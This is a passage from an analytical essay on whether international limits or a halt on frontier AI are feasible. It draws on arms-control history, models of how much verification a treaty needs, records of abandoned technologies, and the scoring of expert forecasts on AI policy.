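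The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was much easier to agree on. The United States had already given up its own programme, many officials thought germs made poor weapons, and the treaty didn't require inspections, which governments might have opposed. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

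Governments tried in the 1990s to add inspections to the convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against them for fear of losing trade secrets. Daley adds that governments quarrelled over export controls and their own defensive research, and that the technology was another obstacle, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons.

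In the missile and chemical cases, pessimists underestimated what governments would let inspectors see. In the biological case, governments agreed on a treaty quickly by leaving out inspections, and the Soviet Union took advantage of their absence to break it. Some treaties may be easy to adopt because they require little of governments.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, only partly explains why deals are rare, because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that governments refuse because inspectors who see everything may also learn how to attack them. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating without endangering a state that complies.

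In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, monitoring deters cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the cheater loses if the deal collapses, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying.

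Suppose that S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, the monitor needs to detect about 22% of unfinished efforts. If the chance is 20%, it needs to detect 63%. Suppose also that any monitoring good enough to detect more than half would reveal so many weaknesses that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. A treaty is then possible in the slower case, where the chance is 10%, but not in the faster one, where it is 20%.

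Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which took years to build in the open and were easy for spies to count. They never limited aircraft. Inspectors could have checked aircraft factories, but the British feared that inspections would expose how poorly prepared they were for war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had stopped, inspectors would have had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that guarded him. Meanwhile, the CIA was using inspection teams to contact people plotting his overthrow. Without the access inspectors needed, the United States stayed suspicious and invaded.

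These cases fit the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman chose only a few. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and the test ban partly supports them. The Soviet Union feared espionage, but it had already offered three inspections, and four more would probably have revealed little extra. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are hard to satisfy only because the trade-off rules out inspections thorough enough to convince them. This argument explains the dispute over Saddam's palaces better than the dispute over the last four inspections in 1963.

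### Secrets in the data centre

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended this theory in *Dual Use Deception* to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They argue that arms control is hardest when a monitor can't easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is deeply built into the economy and the armed forces. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they place AI in this "dead zone". An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's other weapons, but an inspector of an AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for its use, which could expose military and commercial secrets. They conclude that controlling AI itself will fail, and propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly different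 from civilian AI.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same theory and agrees that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but argues that controlling superintelligence alone is more feasible. A project to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. Governments could also keep these data centres separate from computers that serve the armed forces. Scher and Thiergart likewise recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, and rate this as highly feasible within one to two years.

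The two arguments are partly about different tasks. Vaynman and Volpe mostly discuss checking how a country uses AI, whereas a halt or a compute cap requires checking whether a very large training run is taking place. On that narrower task, *The Manhattan Trap* has the better case, but it concedes that the case weakens if training needs less compute or can be spread across many sites. Another difficulty, Daley notes, is that a single computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a record of its use could show a rival how fast a country can mobilise its computing power.

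In the model, rapid progress in AI raises λ, and the belief that the winner will dominate the world raises G, so both require better monitoring. Fear of catastrophe has the opposite effect, because a government that dreads a race loses more if the deal collapses. If S rises from 10 to 20 in the faster example, the share of violations that the monitor must detect falls from 63% to 19%. Two experts could therefore agree about what the sensors can detect and still disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable, because one thinks an AI race is more dangerous than the other does.

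Better monitoring technology doesn't always help. Daley warns that AI could extract secrets from records that look harmless today. The inspected government might then release less, its rival would grow more suspicious, and opponents of the treaty would demand more intrusive checks. He proposes letting the inspected side verify what inspectors collected and kept, though he considers this unproven against a hostile state. The INF sensor is an encouraging precedent because it revealed one fact about each missile and concealed the rest.

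That sensor had something definite to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, and that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is another reason plans for an AI treaty start with chips.

### Technologies that nobody built

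Governments and companies have also dropped technologies without a treaty. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and governance, has compiled a long list of delayed or abandoned technologies, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons to control the weather, radioactive "death dust" and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Edward Teller, the American physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. By Maas's count, governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

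Maas argues that we underestimate how common restraint is. People remember the weapons that governments built, but histories mention plans that came to nothing only briefly, if at all. People also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas concludes that the usual pessimism about halting AI is overdone, though he doesn't claim that a halt is wise or likely.

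The argument about memory is convincing, but it needs a second correction. Suppose that governments seriously considered 40 dangerous technologies, built 20 and dropped 20, and that we remember all of the first group but only five of the second. Governments then seem to have shown restraint in five of 25 cases, or 20%, when the true figure is 50%. Now suppose that they dropped 14 of the 20 because those were useless or too expensive. Of the 26 technologies worth building, they held back from six, or 23%, so in this invented example the second correction almost cancels the first.

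Many of Maas's cases look like decisions about cost or usefulness. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned death dust even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed, which suggests they didn't much want it. Rivalries among officials ended the Soviet internet and French hovertrain projects. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate, but says that safety, treaties or public pressure seem to have mattered in a few cases. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are his best evidence, since nobody thought the bomb was useless.

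The cancelled projects show that raising a technology's cost can stop it. But like Grace's examples, they provide little evidence about whether rival governments would give up a technology they believed to be affordable and decisive.

### Choosing the comparison

The next table gives rough records for several reference classes that someone taking an outside view of AI policy might choose.

| Reference class | Question | Record |
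|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, every country that considered them | Did it stop short of building them? | About 70% did |
| Nuclear weapons, permanent members of the UN Security Council | Did it stop short of building them? | 0 of 5 |
| Weapons of doubtful military value: biological, chemical, weather and radiological | Did Washington and Moscow both officially give them up? | 4 of 4 |
| Profitable civilian technology | Did governments halt it? | Rarely; they usually regulated it |

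The first row uses Maas's count and the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. If ten of 31 countries built them, 68% stopped, and if ten of 38 did, 74% stopped. Many of the countries that stopped had a powerful ally to protect them or came under heavy pressure. The United States and China are more like the five countries in the second row. None of those five showed restraint, but that doesn't make restraint impossible. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, would put the chance of restraint in the next case at 14%. But the rule assumes independent cases, and the later countries built the bomb partly because the earlier ones had it.

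The apparently perfect record in the third row does not account for violations. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban, and Britain and its allies accuse Russia of breaking the chemical weapons ban. The other two of the four agreements have no known major violation.

The last row has no percentage because nobody has a complete list of profitable technologies that governments considered halting. Governments license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations, so licensing AI has plenty of precedent. Bans on profitable products are rarer. Governments did phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but manufacturers could sell substitutes. An AI company told to stop improving its models has no obvious substitute to sell, apart from more use of its existing models.

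Private ownership may be the most important of three features of AI that weaken these comparisons. Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes and could cancel them, whereas frontier AI is built by private companies that can lobby or sue to stop restrictions. Private ownership can also make restrictions more feasible, because a government may find it easier to restrain a company than to give up its own weapons.

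AI also makes money long before it has the abilities people fear most. An unfinished bomb earns nothing, so a government that cancels one gives up only a future weapon. Maas lists long development without early profit among the conditions that have favoured restraint, and accepts that AI mostly lacks these conditions. This weakens comparisons with nuclear and germ weapons. It matters less for comparisons with civilian technologies, most of which were also profitable, but rival armed forces rarely competed over civilian technologies such as medicines.

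The third difference is speed. The partial test ban took five years from the Geneva conference, the INF Treaty seven from the first talks, and the chemical ban more than a decade. A fixed compute cap might last only two to four years before better algorithms undermined it. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Negotiators can move quickly when they set inspections aside, as they did in July 1963, but the biological ban shows that doing so is risky.

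No single class of treaty fits AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that AI poses a danger of extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and that limiting it would sacrifice profits, as environmental rules do. Finke also found that none of the major treaties in the survey specifies the conditions under which the treaty has served its purpose and ends. A moratorium that lasts until AI is safe would need such a condition, so even the treaties that worked are an incomplete model for it.

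The best comparison also depends on the policy. Medicines and aircraft are a reasonable starting point for an American licensing law. For a halt agreed between the United States and China, the nuclear test-ban talks are probably a closer comparison than any whole class of cases, since they too involved two leading rivals, uncertain detection and a fear of spies. Those talks led to a pause in testing that lasted less than three years, and then to a treaty that didn't cover the tests hardest to check.

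## Whether experts' feasibility judgments are calibrated

The seismologists who advised on the test ban gave numerical estimates, so later measurements could show how far off they were. People who call an AI policy infeasible rarely give a number, and many don't give a date either, so nobody can check whether their judgments are good.

### How to score a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events she calls 20% likely will take place. To measure accuracy, researchers often use the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each yes-or-no question, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions:

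Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that governments consider ten policies and adopt two. A pessimist who gave each policy a 5% chance scores

(2 × 0.95² + 8 × 0.05²) / 10 = 0.1825

Someone who gave each policy a 20% chance scores

(2 × 0.80² + 8 × 0.20²) / 10 = 0.16

The second forecaster did better. Nearly all of the pessimist's score comes from the two policies that governments adopted, because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. But the second forecaster, though perfectly calibrated, could not tell which two policies governments would adopt. Someone who gave those two an 80% chance and the other eight a 5% chance would have scored 0.01.

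Ten cases are also too few to prove that the pessimist was wrong, because the result could be luck. If 5% was the right figure for each policy, and the ten were independent, governments would still adopt two or more of them about 9% of the time.

A forecast that a policy is "infeasible" can't be given a Brier score until the word is assigned a probability. If it means 0%, calling all ten of our policies infeasible scores 0.20, which is worse than the pessimist's score. If it means "less than one in five", it might have been reasonable for all ten. The speaker can choose the meaning afterwards and, if there was no deadline, can also say that the policy came later than the period under discussion. Even very thoughtful people talk this way. *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* (Habryka and Soares, 2023) discusses whether new government interest in AI had improved humanity's chances,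 and in it Soares guessed that it had doubled them, "from ~0% to ~0%".

### What experts have put on record

Most surveys of AI policy experts contain little that could be scored for accuracy. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) is the survey that deals most directly with feasibility. Of the 303 experts invited to judge 27 measures that AI companies could take, 76 completed the survey. They could rate how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk or tick a box marked "Not feasible".

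At least 91% of the experts treated each measure as technically feasible. They most often doubted checks on customers' identities, which 9% considered infeasible, and techniques for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, which 8% considered infeasible. The measure closest to a halt would have an outside body set red lines and companies prepared to stop development immediately if a model crossed one. About 97% thought this feasible, and between 51% and 78% thought it would work, depending on the risk.

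These figures are less impressive than they look. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume a legal mandate, good execution and capable oversight, which removes most of the reasons for calling a policy infeasible. Experts were to tick the box for infeasibility only if the science or technology behind a measure was too immature. The 91% also seems to include everyone who left the box unticked, even those who answered "I don't know". Of the 24 experts who commented on feasibility, several were much more doubtful. Some thought, for example, that nobody could yet assess a model's risks before training it.

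In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that governments should be able to enforce them (1.46). They disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by training compute (0.28). The next most divisive statement was that a model's capabilities should determine whether to pause its development.

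In the public consultation that accompanied the survey, supporters of compute thresholds argued that compute is easy to measure and lets a regulator act before a model exists. Critics replied that compute is a poor guide to risk, that companies can game the number, and that better algorithms soon make a threshold obsolete. Both sides were mostly discussing whether thresholds are a good idea. Similarly, an expert could have agreed with every statement about pausing and still believed that no government would ever order a pause.

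The Delphi study by Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, comes closer to a forecast. In a Delphi study, panelists answer questions anonymously over several rounds. This one had two rounds in mid-2024 and 29 European participants in all, from universities, think tanks, EU institutions and a few companies. They rated the likelihood and desirability of various developments on five-point scales.

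| Statement | Unlikely or very unlikely | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next few years, safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models | 46% | 9% | 48% |
| By the end of the decade, robust instruments of global AI governance will exist | 37% | 28% | 86% |

Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a desirability-probability gap, since the panel often thought the best policies were among the least likely. This suggests that the experts were not simply predicting what they wanted. But "unlikely" could mean 5% to one person and 35% to another, and "the next few years" has no clear end. The second statement has a deadline, after which we will know whether the panel leaned the right way, but not how well calibrated anyone was.

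The questions in *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) were even further from forecasting. The survey covered the views of 51 experts on 50 practices that AI companies might adopt, including pausing development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. On average, 85% of respondents agreed that companies should follow each practice. This is good evidence that the field agreed early on about what companies ought to do, but it provides no evidence about whether companies would do it.

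*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make monthly forecasts about AI, giving probabilities and dates. In May and June 2026 the panel forecast when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts who expected a restriction early pointed to the EU's new powers and to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, while those who expected it late thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

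On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. These were very similar to the event in the experts' forecast, but they did not count because Anthropic had already released the model, so the forecast is still open.

### Forecasts that have reached their deadlines

A few groups have made forecasts about AI policy that can now be checked. In spring 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 experienced forecasters and AI specialists. An average of five or six people answered each question, and the published figures are medians.

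Metaculus also collects forecasts from its members. One question, from May 2023, was about a joint promise by at least three frontier companies to constrain their AI's capabilities. Another, from March 2024, was about a pause in large training runs by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative estimated the chance that Congress would enact binding AI rules before 2026.

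Two more forecasts, both about California, come from Manifold, a website where people bet play money. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. In the market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, traders gave a 77% chance that Gavin Newsom would veto the bill. The other market was *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*

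| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US requires reports of large training runs by 2026 (Metaculus workshop) | 15% | Yes, in 2023, but the next administration revoked the order | 0.7225 |
| US restricts training compute by 2025, if no AI catastrophe comes first (Metaculus workshop) | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Three companies promise to constrain capabilities before 2026 (Metaculus) | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
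| A leading company pauses large training runs before 2026 (Metaculus) | 2.5% | No | 0.0006 |
| SB 1047 becomes law in 2024 (Manifold) | 23% | No | 0.0529 |
| California enacts an AI safety law in 2025 (Manifold) | 47% | Yes | 0.2809 |
| Congress enacts binding AI rules before 2026 (RAND) | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

The Brier score for all seven forecasts is about 0.154. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the forecasters knew something. They expected about 1.1 of the seven events to happen, and two did. This is only weak evidence that they were too pessimistic, because two or more events would still have happened 29% of the time if all seven probabilities had been correct and the events independent.

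The first row accounts for two-thirds of the total error. Workshop participants gave a reporting requirement a 15% chance, and President Biden imposed one by executive order within months. If we instead read the question as asking whether the rule would still be in force at the start of 2026, the answer is no and the overall score drops to about 0.05, which would make the forecasters look excellent. Their measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on how we read one question that five or six people answered.

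The forecasts also come from different stages before their deadlines, and late ones are easier. On Metaculus, the forecast that three companies would make a joint promise fell from 10% to 0.5% as the deadline approached. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) was posted in October 2023, and Metaculus settled it as yes the following July. The forecast then stood at 99%, but the EU had already adopted the act, so the figure doesn't show what people thought while the outcome was in doubt.

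Forecasters have also been too optimistic about regulation. In September 2024, the post *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?* questioned the betting odds, since governors sign most bills. Newsom usually vetoed around 15%, so a forecaster who relied on that figure would have given the bill an 85% chance of becoming law. IAPP's *Last minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes* (2024) reports that he vetoed it just before the deadline. People who looked at the details did better, noticing that an unusual number of Democrats had opposed the bill or failed to vote, and that Newsom probably had national ambitions. The outside view usually has a good record, but the reference class of all Californian bills was too broad to be much use here.

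One commenter on that post put the chance of a veto at about 60% and said his bet on Manifold was largely "an emotional hedge". He wanted the bill to pass and had bet against it to soften the disappointment of a veto. Market prices therefore don't always reflect what traders believe, especially in small markets with play money.

A forecast from the Metaculus workshop also looks too optimistic now. It gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit before 2027 to constrain the development or deployment of their models. With less than a month left, the closest they have come is Altman's and Musk's support for Amodei's September plan, and that support did not bind their companies to anything.

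The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten written predictions each year and grades them the next. Of the 69 graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Seven of the predictions from 2022 onwards were about policy, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists three of these as hits, three as partly right and one as a miss. One hit was a pessimistic prediction from 2023 that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. The miss was a prediction from 2022 that an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the EU would back a proposal to regulate AI laboratories like biosafety laboratories.

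The report's editors grade themselves and don't attach probabilities, so we can't tell from their record whether they are calibrated. But they observe that most of their wrong predictions were wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022. The biosafety prediction may also have been early, since members of Congress have now proposed that the government approve advanced models before release. For someone deciding whether to prepare a policy, the grades make being a few years early look like a much bigger mistake than it is.

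Habryka expected in late 2023 that AI companies would not slow down or change much in the following year, and he was right. He also thought that autumn's government measures might change companies' behaviour in two or three years. Soares thought that regulators usually take decades, and sometimes a disaster or two, to go from requiring paperwork to effectively banning something. Three years later, American officials in effect require approval before release, but there is no statute and nothing close to a ban. Both men could reasonably say that events fit what they wrote.

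Several forecasts about stronger policies are still open. The 2023 workshop gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs by 2030, and a 7% chance that governments would enforce usage-tracking firmware on chips by 2028. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 35% chance that the US government would mandate safety checks for AI models by January 2029.

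Precise wording makes a forecast checkable, but the question may then exclude the form that regulation actually takes. In mid-2026, 820 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 21% chance that the United States would adopt an AI safety law or executive order by 31 December 2026. The rules, as reproduced on Manifold, require a law or executive order that places at least one new safety requirement on a private AI company. Approvals that officials extract by informal pressure would not count, so the answer could be no even in a year when the federal government did more to control AI releases than ever before. Similarly, while the RAND question was open, Congress passed a law against publishing intimate AI-generated images without consent, but the law did not count because it regulates content, not AI systems.

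### What forecasting research shows about long-range questions

Researchers have studied political forecasting far more thoroughly than AI policy forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also works on the expert panel described above, collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that the experts on average barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, and experts the media often consulted tended to be more overconfident.

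When Tetlock's experts called an event impossible or nearly impossible, it happened about 15% of the time. More than a quarter of the events they considered certain didn't happen. AI policy may be more or less predictable than the politics Tetlock studied, so the error rates may differ. But his results are still a good reason to expect a substantial error rate when experts call a policy infeasible.

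Later work was more encouraging. Tetlock and his colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. The top 2%, whom they called "superforecasters", remained unusually accurate in later years, so most of their success was not luck. Brief training, working in teams and averaging many forecasts all improved accuracy. Experts on AI policy could presumably improve in the same ways.

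But most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, and the organisers picked ones whose answers were uncertain. A claim such as "there will be no global halt before 2040" differs in both respects. Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the accuracy of experts in Tetlock's earlier study fell towards chance for events about five years away. Some slow-moving questions may be easier. In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and others scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

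Even good forecasters struggle to predict fast-moving technology. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. People whose views on a pause depend on how soon dangerous AI will arrive need to forecast the technology as well as the politics.

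Calibration is also hard to check when events are rare. Suppose one expert gives each of ten drastic policies a 1% chance, another gives each 5%, and governments adopt none of them. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, both nearly perfect. The outcomes favour the first expert's figure by a factor of only about 1.5, and it would take 56 independent policies, all of which failed, to raise that factor to ten. There will never be 56 separate proposals for a global halt, so we cannot learn from the record whether a halt has a 1% or a 5% chance, though the difference could matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to work on one.

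### Attempts that nobody makes

All the forecasts in the table are about whether something will happen. In the two-factor formula, that probability combines the probability of a serious attempt with the probability that an attempt would succeed. When nobody makes an attempt, we learn only about the first of these.

Two experts can both forecast a 1% chance of a global halt each year, one because they think a halt would collapse and the other because they think no government will try. As long as nobody tries, both will earn the same excellent score for accuracy. Their track records therefore wouldn't help a president predict what would happen if she did try.

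Forecasters can address this with conditional questions, such as "if the United States formally proposes a halt, will China accept within two years?" Most of the questions at the Metaculus workshop were conditional. Participants put the chance of American compute restrictions by 2025 at 10%, but at 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first. On most platforms, a conditional forecast is scored only if the condition comes true. If each policy has a 5% chance of being seriously attempted, forecasters would need about 20 such questions to expect to score one. The condition must also be clear. The workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that led at least one senior official of a major power to express concern publicly, which covers everything from an embarrassing accident to mass death.

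The policies politicians attempt are not a fair sample of all possible policies, because politicians prefer to attempt what they think will pass. Suppose there are 100 possible policies. Twenty are easy and would succeed 80% of the time, and 80 are hard and would succeed 10% of the time. If politicians attempt 15 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones, they can expect about 63% of their attempts to succeed. If they attempted the other 80, they could expect about 14% to succeed. An observer who extrapolated from the first group would be far too optimistic about the second.

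Bills that legislators introduce only for publicity lower the measured success rate of policy proposals, but their failures are weak evidence of what a serious effort would achieve. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as an attempt before looking at the results.

The few serious attempts to pass frontier AI laws have mostly involved easier policies. The EU succeeded. California failed to enact SB 1047, but the next year it passed a law that mainly requires transparency. These cases are some evidence that determined legislators can pass moderate rules, even after a failed attempt. They provide no evidence on whether a halt would hold, because no government has tried one.

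### Does it matter who is judging?

A company's staff may call a policy infeasible because it would cost the company money, while campaigners may call it feasible because they have devoted their careers to it. Funders may prefer to believe that the projects they paid for can succeed. Experts themselves worry about such conflicts of interest. In Schuett and colleagues' thresholds survey, the second most popular of the 98 statements was that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set.

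The same survey contains the clearest evidence that where experts work affects their views. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on whether regulators should use training compute to pick out models for closer examination, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). However, only about 25 of those who completed the survey worked in the private sector, and the statements were about what regulators and companies should do, not whether it was feasible.

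In the 2023 survey, by contrast, Schuett and colleagues found that staff of AI laboratories supported the proposed safety practices more strongly (an average of 1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36). The two results are compatible. The researchers chose the 2023 participants for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the laboratory staff were probably not typical of their companies, and the private sector in the later survey was not limited to laboratories. It is also easier to endorse a practice that your employer can adopt voluntarily than a threshold that a regulator will apply to the company.

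Feasibility ratings can depend on who responds. Based on the percentages that Uuk and colleagues published, about 52 of the experts they invited worked in industry, and only six of them (12%) completed the survey, compared with about 30 of 103 (29%) from non-profits. The near-unanimous judgment that all 27 measures were feasible therefore came mostly from people who would not have to carry them out. Three of the six researchers behind the survey worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had called for the 2023 pause. The Delphi panel also had few respondents from industry, with two in the first round and one in the second.

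Campaigners don't always overrate their own cause, though. The Future of Life Institute helped to organise the 2023 workshop, and the participants gave a chance of 16% or less to most of the policies the institute might have wanted. They were too pessimistic about the one policy that clearly did happen soon afterwards. Perhaps having to state a number discouraged wishful thinking, or perhaps the experienced forecasters in each group did.

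There is almost no evidence on whether funders' feasibility judgments are calibrated. The 2023 sample included Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, but the researchers did not report funders' answers separately. Funders' forecasts would be especially worth recording because a funder's opinion that a policy is hopeless could influence what dozens of other people work on.

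Insiders can fairly reply that they disagree with outsiders because they know more. Engineers at AI companies know which rules they could evade and which would stop useful work, and they often can't publish the details. The dispute over compute thresholds is a good test of this reply. Critics said in 2024 that training compute was a poor guide to capability and would become a worse one. Kaplan's figures gave them some support, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. If people in the private sector foresaw this, their scepticism was at least partly based on knowledge. But the statement they rejected was only about using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and the EU's lower threshold might still serve that purpose, so self-interest may explain the part of their scepticism that knowledge doesn't.

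A change of mind can also help distinguish the two explanations. In 2025, Amodei thought much less was possible than he did in 2026. He ran the same company throughout, so his role alone can't explain both views, though the company's interests may have changed along with its lead.

Inside knowledge helps most with technical questions, such as whether an auditor could tell training from inference. It is less obviously useful for predicting what Congress or the Chinese government will do, and Tetlock found that beyond a modest level, extra expertise added little to political forecasts. For one question on its 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both AI experts and superforecasters how likely governments were to restrict a model's release, and the median answer in both groups was a 50% chance by 2030.

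## Whether calling a policy infeasible makes it so

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast that a treaty will fail can affect the outcome, because the people who would have to negotiate the treaty may hear it and decide not to try. Some pessimistic forecasts about AI policy may therefore come true partly because influential people believed them.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described a sound bank whose customers hear a false rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads to new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". He warned that the prophet will then cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the start.

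An expert's judgment that a policy is infeasible can be self-fulfilling only if it is false at first. A global halt, for example, must have had a reasonable chance of succeeding until people heard that it had none. If the halt would have failed however hard governments tried, an expert who called it infeasible was right.

Merton also mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal" or self-defeating prophecy, which fails to come true because people change their behaviour in response to it. A warning that the United States will have too few trained inspectors by 2028 would defeat itself if Congress responded by paying for training. Optimistic forecasts can also defeat themselves. If campaigners announce that a halt is certain to pass, their supporters may relax while AI companies lobby harder against it.

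A wrong judgment that a policy is infeasible can look right if it discourages governments from trying. In the earlier formula, the chance of adoption is the chance of a serious attempt times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that governments are 20% likely to attempt a treaty and that an attempt would succeed 60% of the time, so the chance of a treaty is 12%. If respected experts then call the treaty hopeless and the chance of an attempt drops to 5%, the chance of a treaty falls to 3%. The experts will probably seem to have been right, although an attempt would still succeed 60% of the time.

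A judgment can be shown to be self-fulfilling by looking at places where people stopped believing it. Merton described white American trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Exclusion had left many of those workers with little choice but to take strikers' jobs, and in industries where unions admitted them, Black strikebreaking almost disappeared. This test isn't yet possible for a global halt, because no group of governments has acted on the belief that one is feasible.

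### What rivals expect of each other

In the stag hunt based on Carlsmith's example, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to do the same. Suppose both countries put that chance at 60%. Both hold back, and each gets a payoff of 0.63. Now suppose a prominent expert persuades both that the chance is only 50%. Each then expects 0.395 from holding back and 0.415 from rushing, so both rush and end up with 0.33. Only their beliefs about each other have changed, but each now sees the other rush, as the expert warned it might.

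Carlsmith warns that if a country assumes its opponents will obviously defect and acts on that assumption, it may well cause them to defect. He adds that cooperation becomes more likely the more credibly each side shows that it is willing to cooperate.

For a statement to have this effect, the game must be a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. Governments must also trust the speaker more than their own intelligence services, and their beliefs must already be close to the threshold. A fall from 90% to 80%, or from 40% to 30%, changes nothing because it does not cross the threshold.

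The last condition probably isn't met today. If Washington puts the chance of Chinese restraint at around 10%, another pessimistic essay can do little harm, and an optimistic one would help only if it raised that estimate by at least 47 points. American bank runs became rare after the government began insuring deposits in the 1930s, because savers no longer had to guess what other savers would do. A treaty with inspections and penalties would similarly reassure rival governments, and more reliably than encouraging words.

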